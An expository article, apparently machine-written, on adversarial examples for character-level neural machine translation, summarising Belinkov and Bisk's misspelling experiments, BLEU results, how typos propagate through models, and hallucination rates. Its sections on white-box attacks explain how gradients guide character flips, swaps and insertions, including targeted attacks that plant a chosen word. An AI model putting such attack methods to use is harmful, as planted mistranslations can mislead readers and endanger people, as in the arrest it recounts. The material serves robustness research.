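# Adversarial examples for character-level neural machine translation

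## Character-level translation and adversarial examples

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate sentences from one language into another. A character-level system works from the letters of the source sentence instead of whole words. An adversarial example is a source sentence altered, usually by only a few letters, to make the system translate it badly.

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit, with an Arabic greeting that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English (Smith, 2017, *Israel police mistakenly arrest Palestinian man for writing 'good morning' on Facebook*, The Independent). Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement before any Arabic-speaking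 officer had read the post. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest to The Times of Israel, which reported that officers noticed the error only while interrogating him and then released him (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Facebook apologised for what it called an error by its translation systems (Gizmodo, *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*).

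Nobody had tampered with the post, so this was an accident rather than an attack. Its exact cause is less certain than later retellings suggest. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, open with the case and attribute it to a confusion between two Arabic words one character apart. Commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log, under the post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), suggested more than one explanation. The consonants of the word in the post are y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m. Replacing one letter gives "he will slaughter them" (y-dh-b-ḥ-h-m), and dropping one gives a word that can mean "hurt" (y-ṣ-b-h-m). But another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning", which would mean the system confused no letters. Facebook's statement did not settle which explanation was correct.

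### From source sentence to translation

Most of the systems that researchers attacked in 2017 and 2018 use the encoder-decoder with attention from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one per symbol (a word, a piece of a word or a character). It looks up a learned vector for each symbol and runs two recurrent networks over these vectors, one left to right and the other right to left. Each network computes its state at a position from the current symbol and its previous state. The encoder then joins the two states at position $j$ into a vector $h_j$, which depends on the whole sentence but mostly on the symbols near $j$.

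The decoder then produces the translation one symbol at a time. Before each target symbol $y_i$, a small network scores the relevance of every $h_j$. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The weighted sum $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$ is the context for this step. The decoder uses $c_i$, the previous target symbol and its own running state to compute a probability for every entry in the target vocabulary. The weights act as a soft alignment between the two sentences. For example, the French translation of "the" in "the man" depends on the noun, and Bahdanau and colleagues observed that their model gave weight to both English words when it produced the *l'* of *l'homme*.

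The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The last symbol is always an end-of-sentence marker, which lets the model assign probabilities to sentences of every length (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*). Each factor depends on the target words before it, so one wrong word changes the probabilities of all the words that follow.

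Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the log-loss, the quantity that most white-box attacks work on:

$$J(x, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Suppose the correct translation has two symbols, and the model gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The loss $J$ is $-\ln(0.8 \times 0.5) \approx 0.92$. If a typo in the source lowers the second probability to 0.05, the loss rises to about 3.22. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower $J$ over a large set of sentence pairs, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the source $x$ to raise $J$. A high loss means that the correct translation has become improbable, but it doesn't determine which wrong translation the model will produce.

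That depends on decoding, the procedure that picks a sentence using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at every step and never revises its choice, so it can miss the best sentence. Suppose the first word is *good* with probability 0.6 or *fine* with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.5 after *good* and 0.9 after *fine*. Greedy decoding picks *good* and ends with a sentence of probability 0.30, missing the sentence that starts with *fine* and has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps the $b$ best partial translations at each step, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and discards all but the best $b$ results. With $b = 2$, it finds the better sentence in this example.

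In practice a narrow beam works nearly as well as a wide one. Sutskever and colleagues combined five networks for English-to-French translation and measured BLEU scores (overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100) of 33.00 with a beam of 1, 34.50 with a beam of 2 and 34.81 with a beam of 12. But wide beams also find more translations that are probable mainly because they are short, since each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes a common remedy, which is to divide the log probability by the sentence length.

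Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy decoding to compare attacks, because gradients do not pass correctly through an ordinary beam search. They used a beam of 4 to compare differently trained models. The choice of decoder affects the results, so the two sets of scores do not match exactly.

### Words, characters and the pieces in between

Early neural translation systems used whole words as symbols, so they needed a fixed vocabulary. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the 30,000 most frequent words in each language and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" marker. Their best model after the standard training time scored 26.75 BLEU on the full test set and 34.16 on the sentences without unknown words. Some of this large gap probably arises because those sentences are also easier in other ways.

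A larger vocabulary helps only so far, because choosing each target word takes more computation as the vocabulary grows, and some languages form new words all the time. German writes "sewage water treatment plant" as one word, *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage*. A human translator who has never seen it can work out its meaning from its parts, but a word-level model treats the whole word as a single unit. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) examined 100 rare words from German training text and found 56 compounds and 21 names. Inflection causes the same difficulty in languages with rich morphology, such as Czech, Finnish and Turkish. One verb has dozens of forms, many of them rare, and a word-level model treats each form as unrelated to the others.

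Their remedy was the subword unit, a frequent string of characters that serves as one input symbol. They learned these units by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. BPE starts with every word split into characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. From the toy dictionary *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, it learns units including *low* and a word-final *er*. It can then split the unseen word *lower* into two units that the model already has vectors for. Common words end up as single units, while rare words are split into several.

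Translating at the character level removes the segmentation step and leaves no unknown words unless a letter is itself unknown, but it also makes the input longer. In *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*, Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016) estimate that a sentence has six to eight times as many characters as words. Attention relates every target position to every source position, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the length.

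Lee and colleagues' char2char system takes characters as input and produces characters as output. It slides convolutional filters along the source sentence, each of which has learned to detect patterns of one to eight neighbouring characters. To shorten the source, it keeps only each filter's strongest response in every stretch of five characters. The recurrent encoder and the attention then work on these stretches, which may cross word boundaries.

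Nematus (Sennrich, Firat and colleagues, 2017) is a toolkit for training encoder-decoders close to the Bahdanau design. The Nematus models in the robustness studies use BPE units. Each unit has its own entry in a table of learned vectors, but the table does not record how the unit is spelled.

The charCNN encoder keeps the word as its unit but computes each word's vector from its letters, again using convolutional filters and keeping each filter's strongest response anywhere in the word. *Character-based Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2016) adapted this encoder from a language model and scored 21.40 BLEU on German-to-English, compared with 18.83 for the same system with ordinary word vectors. The decoder still chose whole words from a fixed list, so the system could read any German word but could produce only the English words on that list or the unknown marker.

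Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested all three systems on misspelled text and found them fragile. They used char2char and Nematus models that other groups had already trained, but trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks. These transcripts provided 210,000 German-English sentence pairs, compared with 4.2 million in the BPE study's English-German training set. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a charCNN model trained on the same TED collection. The charCNN scores from these papers come from small models of 2017 and 2018, and do not show how the much larger systems that came later would perform.

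### What makes an example adversarial

Research on adversarial examples developed mostly around image recognition, where much of its vocabulary originated. The change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one is called the perturbation. An attacker can shift every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see, in the direction that raises the loss, and the classifier may then mislabel a picture that looks unchanged.

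Little of this applies to text. Characters are discrete, so a small step along the gradient leads to an input that doesn't correspond to any character. The attacker has to search among whole edits instead, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A sentence of 100 characters with 60 possible replacements for each allows 6,000 single replacements, but nearly 18 million pairs of them. The edits are also easy to see. One successful attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues changes *Psychotherapeut* to *Psy6hothearpeiut*.

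A harder problem is that there is no agreed way to measure the distance between sentences. With images, limiting how much each pixel can change is a fair, if rough, guarantee that the content stays the same. Limiting the number of changed characters gives no such guarantee. The German words *Nacht* ("night") and *nackt* ("naked") differ by one letter, and a system is right to translate them differently. By contrast, Belinkov and Bisk asked a German speaker to translate a sentence in which nearly every longer word was scrambled, and the speaker had no trouble. Ebrahimi and colleagues dealt with cases like *Nacht* and *nackt* by forbidding any edit that produced another word in the model's vocabulary. This rule excludes the obvious cases, but a word missing from a vocabulary drawn from TED talks can still be a real word.

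The perturbations in this literature mostly use four character-level edits. A flip replaces one character (*morning* becomes *mofning*), a swap exchanges two neighbouring characters (*monring*), an insert adds a character (*mornming*) and a delete removes one (*mornig*).

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would raise the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, and either tests sentences on the model and observes its output or edits the text without querying it. The random typos in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments count as black-box adversarial examples, but they were chosen without using the model's output, so they are closer to a measure of ordinary fragility than a search for the worst case. A white-box search is meant to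 find the worst case for a particular model and sentence, but it may miss it because the gradient estimates are approximate.

They also differ in what the attacker wants, and here the log-loss gives a compact definition for each goal:

- An untargeted attack only aims to make the translation worse. The attacker looks for edits that maximise $J(x, y)$, the loss on the whole correct translation.
- A controlled attack aims to remove one chosen word $t$ from the translation, for instance a "not". The attacker maximises $J(x, y_t)$, the loss on that word alone.
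- A targeted attack aims to put a chosen new word $t'$ in place of $t$. The attacker minimises $J(x, y_{t'})$, which makes the new word as probable as possible.

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones and potentially much more harmful. An untargeted attack succeeds with any bad translation, and a reader would recognise most of these as garbage. Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate this with the Facebook case, where translating "good morning" as "fish bicycle" would have been equally wrong but would not have sent anyone to jail. A targeted attack has to produce one specific word out of tens of thousands and leave the rest of the sentence fluent enough to believe.

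### Scoring the damage

Nearly all the studies report damage in BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. It measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference. In the form found in *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013),

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with no sequence counted more often than the reference contains it. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference. In that case it is $e^{1 - r/c}$, for a reference of $r$ words and a translation of $c$ words. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

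Suppose the reference is "the police did not find a weapon in the car" and a translation drops "not", giving "the police did find a weapon in the car". All 9 of the translation's words occur in the reference, as do 7 of its 8 two-word sequences, 5 of its 7 three-word sequences and 3 of its 6 four-word sequences. The product of the four shares is 0.3125, and its fourth root is about 0.748. The reference has 10 words and the translation 9, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1/9} \approx 0.895$. The BLEU score is therefore 66.9, which is very high for a translation that reverses the meaning. A correct translation, "Officers found no weapon in the vehicle", scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

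Researchers reduce the second problem by adding up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score, so that single unlucky sentences matter less. A fall from 35 to 5 BLEU over a thousand sentences is good evidence that a system has broken down. Pooling does not help with the first problem, however, and a controlled attack that deletes every "not" might barely change the score.

Later work also uses two other scores, chrF and COMET. chrF compares overlapping character sequences instead of word sequences, so it gives partial credit for a word with the right stem but the wrong ending. COMET uses a neural network trained on human quality ratings, which takes the source, the translation and the reference and estimates how good a person would find the translation.

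## What random and natural misspellings do to a translation

A simple way to measure the effect of misspellings is to misspell words in the source side of a test set, translate it again and compare the BLEU score with the score on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk did this for translation into English, using TED talks with about 800 test sentences in French, 1,400 in German and 1,000 in Czech. They left the English references unchanged, so a system could keep its score only by translating what the speaker had meant.

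Each language had its own charCNN model, trained on 235,000 sentence pairs for French but only 122,000 for Czech. The pretrained char2char and Nematus models covered only German and Czech, so French has only the charCNN model. None of these models had misspellings added to their training text.

### Five kinds of noise

Four of the noises are synthetic, meaning that a program makes up the errors. The fifth uses errors that people really made.

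| Noise | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters, but never the first or last letter of the word | *noise* → *nosie* |
| Middle Random | Shuffles all the letters except the first and last | *noise* → *nisoe* |
| Fully Random | Shuffles all the letters | *noise* → *iones* |
| Keyboard Typo | Replaces one letter with a neighbouring key | *noise* → *noide* |
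| Natural | Replaces the word with a recorded human error | *Trotzdem* → *Trozdem* |

Swap and Middle Random leave words of three letters or fewer alone. Fully Random and Keyboard Typo apply to every word.

Natural errors were harder to obtain because Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so they built a look-up table of words and the errors people had made in writing them. The French errors come from Wikipedia's edit history and cover 65,156 words. The German ones combine Wikipedia revisions with texts by language learners and cover only 1,344 words, while the Czech ones come from essays by non-native speakers and cover 6,036. Each word has between two and three recorded errors on average. They then replaced every word in the talks that had an entry with one of its errors, chosen at random.

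This replaced 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. A table of only 1,344 German words can cover 40% of the words in the test set because a few common words make up much of any text. Among words longer than four letters, the share fell to about 25% for German and 32% for Czech.

The resulting text is only partly natural. People made each error, but hardly anyone makes an error in two words out of five. The program also picks errors at random, so a rare error is as likely to be chosen as a common one, and it does so without using the sentence in which the error first occurred.

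Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the natural German errors by hand. Phonetic errors, in which the writer spelled a word as it sounds, made up 34%. For example, German speakers pronounce a final *d* like a *t*, so a writer may misspell *Tut* as *Tud*. Another 32% were omissions, such as *erfaren* for *erfahren* or *sebst* for *selbst*. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters (*Eltren* for *Eltern*), added letters and hard-to-classify mixtures, such as *Deitellhandfachfrau* for *Detailhandelsfachfrau*, a woman who works in retail.

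These percentages are rough because there are only 40 examples, and the true share of phonetic errors could easily be 20% or 50%. Still, the synthetic noises barely cover the two largest groups. None of the four programs deletes letters, and the letter on a neighbouring key rarely sounds like the right one.

The mix of errors also differs between languages. Most of the French errors are wrong accents, wrong verb endings and confusions between words that sound alike. The Czech learners made mistakes in capitalisation, inflection and the choice between consonants such as *z* and *s*. Some errors produce another correctly spelled word, so a dictionary check would not catch them. The German list, for example, contains *zieht* ("pulls") for *sieht* ("sees").

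*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that makes synthetic typos more lifelike by following each language's keyboard layout, favouring longer words and swapping only letters typed with different hands. Readers judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 with typos that ignored the keyboard. The large open models tested also scored higher with the lifelike typos, but these still lowered scores, including in translation. Purely random edits may therefore overstate the harm that ordinary typing errors do.

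### Scores with every eligible word altered

The main results give the BLEU score of each system when the program applied one kind of noise wherever it could:

| Source language and system | Clean | Natural | Keyboard Typo | Swap | Middle Random | Fully Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
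| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 7.13 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 2.88 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 |

Every system loses more than half of its score under every kind of noise. Under Fully Random noise, every system scores below 2, so the translations contain almost none of the references' longer word sequences.

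On German, charCNN keeps more of its score than the other two systems, but it had the advantage of being the only one trained on text from the same collection of talks as the test. On Czech with natural errors, it has the lowest score of the three.

The Keyboard Typo column is more surprising. Nematus scores only 0.61 on German with keyboard typos, compared with 5.16 when the program shuffles the middle of every longer word. Belinkov and Bisk reasoned that typos should be much easier to handle than random shuffling, because a typo leaves most of the word intact. One likely reason for the low score is that a typo introduces a letter that does not belong in the word. Another is that the typos also affect short words such as *der* and *und*, which Middle Random leaves unchanged and which show how the parts of a German sentence relate.

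The types of noise differ in how many words they alter as well as in how they alter them. In the German test set, Swap changes 51.1% of all tokens (words and punctuation marks), Fully Random 76.7% and Natural 37.8%. An average German test sentence has about 19 words, so Swap makes a small change to nine or ten of them. The main scores therefore measure how the systems handle text with far more errors than most people would make, and they do not isolate the effect of a single typo.

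### Lighter damage

Belinkov and Bisk also ran the German test with noise in 10% of the eligible words, then 20%, and so on. These results are more useful for judging how ordinary careless misspellings would affect a translation.

| Noise | Share of tokens altered | Nematus | char2char |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34.22 | 29.97 |
| Natural | 3.7% | 31.27 | 28.15 |
| Natural | 7.6% | 28.52 | 25.59 |
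| Natural | 18.8% | 20.44 | 20.23 |
| Natural | 37.8% | 10.68 | 12.68 |
| Swap | 5.2% | 29.86 | 26.85 |
| Swap | 10.4% | 25.59 | 23.80 |
| Swap | 20.6% | 17.91 | 18.73 |
| Swap | 40.9% | 7.05 | 9.39 |
| Fully Random | 7.7% | 27.16 | 24.33 |
| Fully Random | 38.0% | 8.49 | 8.36 |

Swapping two letters in 5.2% of the tokens, or about one word per sentence, lowers Nematus's score by 4.4 BLEU and char2char's by 3.1, a noticeable but moderate loss. Nematus scores 4 points higher than char2char on clean text, but char2char scores higher once swaps or natural errors affect about a fifth of the tokens.

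Natural errors also look more harmful in this table than in the main results. With about 38% of the tokens altered, Nematus scores 10.68 with natural errors and 8.49 with fully shuffled words (Fully Random). The gap is much wider in the main results (10.68 against 0.29), mostly because Fully Random alters twice as many words there. The kind of error matters more for char2char, which scores 12.68 with natural errors and 8.36 with Fully Random when the same share of tokens is altered.

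A rough calculation helps to interpret these falls. Suppose that each altered source word spoils exactly one word of the translation and leaves all the others as they were. If a share $p$ of the words is altered, a sequence of $n$ words survives with probability $(1-p)^n$. BLEU takes the geometric mean over sequences of one to four words, so the expected score is

$$\text{BLEU}(p) \approx \text{BLEU}(0) \times (1-p)^{(1+2+3+4)/4} = \text{BLEU}(0) \times (1-p)^{2.5}$$

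For Nematus with 5.2% of the tokens swapped, this estimate is 29.9 and the measured score is 29.86. With 37.8% natural errors, the estimate is 10.4 and the measured score is 10.68. For swaps and shuffles, the measured scores drop below the estimate as more tokens are corrupted. At the maximum of 51.1% swapped tokens, the estimate is 5.7 and the measured score is 3.39.

So a large part of the fall in BLEU is what one would expect if Nematus lost only the words that the program altered. The scores for heavily damaged text are the only ones that suggest the errors also spoil the translation of intact words. The agreement with that expectation may be partly luck, because a system might translate some misspelled words correctly and mistranslate the neighbours of others, and the two effects would cancel out in the score.

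Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) had found much the same a few months earlier in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They translated German news into English with two systems, one that read BPE units and one that read characters and built a vector for each word from them. Both systems output BPE units. The three types of noise were character swaps, replacements with random characters, and shuffles of all the letters between a word's first and last.

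| Noise | BPE input | Character input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swaps, 5% chance at each position | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Flips, 5% chance for each character | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Shuffled middles in all words | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The scores for shuffled text are close to those of Nematus and char2char under Middle Random noise (5.16 and 5.46), even though the models and test sets were different. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to TED talks or to one group's models.

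With lighter damage, the character-based system did clearly better. A 5% chance of error per character damages about a quarter of six-letter words. If every damaged word were lost, the calculation above would give both systems about 15 BLEU. The BPE system comes fairly close to that with flips, but the character system scores 21.7 with flips and 25.0 with swaps, so it must have translated many of the damaged words correctly.

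Heigold and colleagues also considered the objection that a faithful translation of corrupted text should be corrupted too. They thought a system should preserve the meaning the writer intended, and scoring against a clean reference builds this view into the test. The view is reasonable for typing errors but harder to defend when an error produces a different word that also makes sense.

One of their examples contains such an error. In February 2017 they gave Google Translate an English sentence about paying for a meal by card, with a few neighbouring letters swapped. Google translated the clean sentence perfectly. In the noisy version, "on the menu" became "no the mneu", and the German translation contained *nicht die Mneu*, "not the Mneu". English readers would easily correct "no" to "on". But another swap turned $10.74 into $1.074, and a reader could not be sure of the original figure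 from the noisy sentence alone.

### The "Cambridge" sentence

To compare machines with people, Belinkov and Bisk used a German version of a text that spread across the internet in 2003. The text says, in scrambled words, that according to a Cambridge University study, the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. The German sentence has 32 words, of which 22 are scrambled and the other ten have only two or three letters each. Unscrambled, it begins *Laut einer Studie der Cambridge Universität spielt es keine Rolle*.

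| Version | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Scrambled source | *Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstiät speilt es kenie Rlloe* |
| German speaker | "According to a study from Cambridge university, it doesn't matter" |
| char2char | "Cambridge Universtätte is one of the most important features" |
| Nematus | "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrant Unievrstilt splashed it kenie Rlloe" |
| charCNN | "According to the [unknown word] of the Cambridge University" |

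The three systems failed in different ways. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, sometimes with further changes, and translated a few of the short intact words. charCNN began well but then produced "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". Its word-level decoder could not copy the German as Nematus did. char2char produced a nearly grammatical statement about the university's important features, then repeated half of it, and left out the claim about letters.

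The Nematus output is probably the least likely of the three to mislead a reader who knows no German, because it is obviously broken. The char2char output looks more like a translation and gives little sign that its meaning differs from the source. BLEU does not reflect how obvious the errors are.

Google's commercial system did no better on the same text in February 2018. Its output began "After being stubbornly defiant, it is clear to kenie Rlloe", and it rendered the German for "the letters in a word" as "the boulders in a Wrot".

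### How well people read jumbled text

The German speaker had never seen the text before and translated it without trouble. The contrast with the machines is striking, but it comes from one person translating one unusually easy sentence.

A language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge looked into the original English text and knew of no such study at the university. The idea goes back to a 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at Nottingham. The researcher also explained that people find the text easy because the short grammatical words are intact, many of the changes swap only neighbouring letters, and the reader can guess what comes next. Other sentences that follow the same rule are much harder, such as one that begins "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (a doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient).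 Stollznow (2026), in *Sramcbled wrods*, makes the same point with a scrambled line of Shakespeare, and adds that people read scrambled text more slowly even when they understand it.

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much swapped letters slow reading. Thirty students read 80 English sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The altered sentences had letters swapped in every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all words. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 words a minute when the swaps were inside the words (*probelm*), 189 at the end (*problme*) and 163 at the beginning (*rpoblem*). The students still answered questions about the content with high accuracy, but half reported not understanding a few words.

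Belinkov and Bisk cite this study for a slowdown of only 11%, but that figure is for the mildest condition. Swaps at the beginning of words slowed readers by 36%. Even so, swaps harm machine translation far more than human reading. With letters swapped inside about 40% of the tokens, Nematus fell from 34.22 to 7.05 BLEU on German, while people reading English with similar damage lost about a tenth of their speed and little of the meaning.

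People find replaced letters harder to read than swapped ones, just as keyboard typos lowered Nematus's scores more than swaps did. Rayner and colleagues report from an earlier experiment that reading took twice as long when similar-looking letters replaced some inside a word (*pncblem* for *problem*). It took four times as long when unrelated letters replaced those at the beginning (*fyoblem*), and comprehension suffered too. Belinkov and Bisk gave no human results for keyboard typos or fully shuffled words, which produced the lowest scores in their main results.

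How well people cope with swapped letters also depends on the language. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed Hebrew-English bilinguals sentences one word at a time, in quick succession, and asked them to repeat the words. Swapping letters made little difference in English, but performance fell sharply in Hebrew. They attribute this to differences in how readers of the two languages organise words in memory. Written Hebrew also usually omits vowels, so each word has fewer extra letters to help a reader guess it, and swapping two may more often produce another real word.

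## How an edited character passes through the model

The translation models of 2017 and 2018 have no separate step for working out which word a misspelling was meant to be. The encoder turns a misspelled word into vectors as it does any other string, and the decoder works from those vectors. How much one edited letter changes them depends on which symbols the encoder reads.

### The word vector in charCNN

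In the charCNN model that Belinkov and Bisk trained, each character has a learned vector of 25 numbers, and 1,000 filters slide along the word. A filter covers six characters at a time, so it has 6 × 25 = 150 weights. At each position it multiplies these weights by the 150 numbers in its window, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function. The encoder keeps only the filter's highest response anywhere in the word. If $c_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th character, the $k$-th number in the word's vector is

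$$f_k = \max_i \tanh\left(w_k \cdot [c_i, c_{i+1}, \dots, c_{i+5}] + b_k\right)$$

where $w_k$ holds the filter's weights and $b_k$ is a learned constant.

The German word *Psychotherapeut* has 15 letters, so a six-letter window fits in 10 positions without padding. Suppose a typo changes the eighth letter, giving *Psychotjerapeut*. Six of the windows contain that letter, from *ychoth* to *herape*. The other four (*Psycho*, *sychot*, *erapeu* and *rapeut*) are unchanged.

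If a filter responded most strongly to one of these four windows, its value stays the same, or rises if the typo creates a stronger match elsewhere. But a filter that responded most strongly to *therap* loses that match, and its value now comes from another window or from a weaker response to the altered letters. The typo therefore changes only some of the 1,000 numbers in the word's vector, and a single typo in a long word may leave enough of them intact for the model to translate the word correctly.

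An attacker who can choose the edits needs very few to remove this protection. Flipping the sixth and tenth letters of *Psychotherapeut* alters all ten windows. The successful attack mentioned earlier, *Psy6hothearpeiut*, combines a flip, a swap and an insertion, and leaves none of the original six-letter windows intact. Short words are vulnerable even to accidental edits, since a word like *Studie* ("study") fits in a single window and any edit changes the input to every filter. This may be one reason why keyboard typos, which also affected short words, lowered charCNN's French and German scores more than swaps did.

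### Subword units

In a BPE model, an edit can change which units the model receives. For example, BPE learns the units *low* and a word-final *er* from a toy dictionary, and splits *lower* into these two units. Swapping two letters to make *lwoer* breaks up *low*, so the split becomes *l*, *w*, *o* and *er*. The model then looks up four vectors instead of two, three of them for single letters. A swap near the end changes the split less, since *lowre* still begins with *low*.

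In a full-sized system, a frequent word is usually a single unit with a vector learned from thousands of sentences. A typo replaces it with fragments that appeared mostly in unrelated words during training. Since the vectors do not record spelling, the model has no direct way to detect that *l*, *w*, *o* is nearly *low*. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that putting a keyboard typo in every word of real text raised one small system's average from 1.25 to 2.71 units per English word.

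Rare symbols seem to do more harm than common ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a test on 200 sentences that a Romanian-English model had translated well. Inserting an "unknown" marker sharply lowered translation quality, especially near the beginning of the sentence. Inserting the common Romanian word *e* in the same places was less likely to derail the translation. This fits the idea that typos harm BPE models by creating unfamiliar fragments. However, an unknown marker is a more extreme case than a rare fragment, and the researchers had picked a model prone to such failures.

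Some edits don't cause the word to be split into smaller units. When *sieht* ("sees") becomes *zieht* ("pulls"), both words are common enough to be single units in a typical vocabulary. The model receives a valid word with the wrong meaning, and the error can be detected only from the rest of the sentence.

### Characters and bytes

The char2char system processes a sentence as a sequence of characters, and a flip changes one of them. The system's filters span at most eight characters, so a flip alters responses in two or three of the five-character stretches that the encoder summarises. An insertion or deletion affects more of the sentence because it shifts every later character by one place. Each later stretch then loses a character at one end and gains one at the other, though its strongest response should often stay the same.

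Byte-level models instead read bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store text. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a German *ä* takes two and a Korean syllable takes three. A typo again changes only a few bytes in a long sequence.

Peters and Martins describe character and byte models as much slower than subword models because their sequences are longer. In the Transformer, which has largely replaced recurrent networks since 2017, every position in a sentence attends directly to every other, so the extra length slows the encoder as well as the decoder.

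However, a small change in the input can change the translation a lot. With a keyboard typo in every word, char2char lost about nine-tenths of its German score. Reading characters gives a model the information it needs to recognise a misspelled word, but the model still has to learn to use it. Char2char was trained on text without added misspellings, so it had few examples from which to learn to treat *Trozdem* like *Trotzdem*.

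### From a damaged vector to a wrong word

The decoder scores each source position's vector to determine how much that position contributes to the context, so a damaged vector can shift the decoder's attention to the wrong word. Suppose the decoder is about to translate the first word of a three-word sentence, and the three positions score 3, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the context comes from the first word. If a typo lowers the first score to 0.5, the weights become 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. More than half of the context then comes from the second word, and the decoder may translate that word too early and leave out the first.

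The decoder can also attend to the correct position but receive a vector that resembles that of a different word. In a recurrent encoder, the edit changes the vectors at neighbouring positions too, because each state depends on the one before it.

When the decoder produces a wrong word, it uses that word as input for the next step. The translation often recovers, with only one or two words wrong, but sometimes the rest of the sentence follows from the mistake instead of the source. If the output is largely or wholly unrelated to the source, researchers call it a hallucination.

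*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes an English-Chinese model that correctly translated two sentences saying that Republicans Abroad was not holding an election or sending delegates to a convention. When Xu and colleagues deleted five letters, so that the text began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", the Chinese output was about the right of administrators to keep or delete comments and did not mention elections.

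Such output can read well. Peters and Martins used a separate language model to score the fluency of translations from French text with swapped letters. Two large systems, NLLB and GPT-3.5, kept producing fluent English as the number of swaps increased, so a reader could not have judged the damage by its fluency.

### How often an edit causes a hallucination

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang et al., 2018) introduced a method for provoking hallucinations and found that many common variants of the translation models of the time were susceptible. Later studies adopted the same basic test. They translate a sentence before and after a small edit, and count a hallucination if the first translation is reasonably good and the second has almost nothing in common with it or with the reference.

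Xu and colleagues ran such a test on 50,000 sentence pairs from their English-Chinese model's training data. They counted a hallucination only when the original translation had a BLEU score above 30 and the overlap between the two translations scored below 3, and they excluded outputs that mostly copied the source. Deleting random letters produced 623 hallucinations, about 1.2% of the sentences. Capitalising random words produced 270, and inserting a random word or punctuation mark at the beginning produced 1,307.

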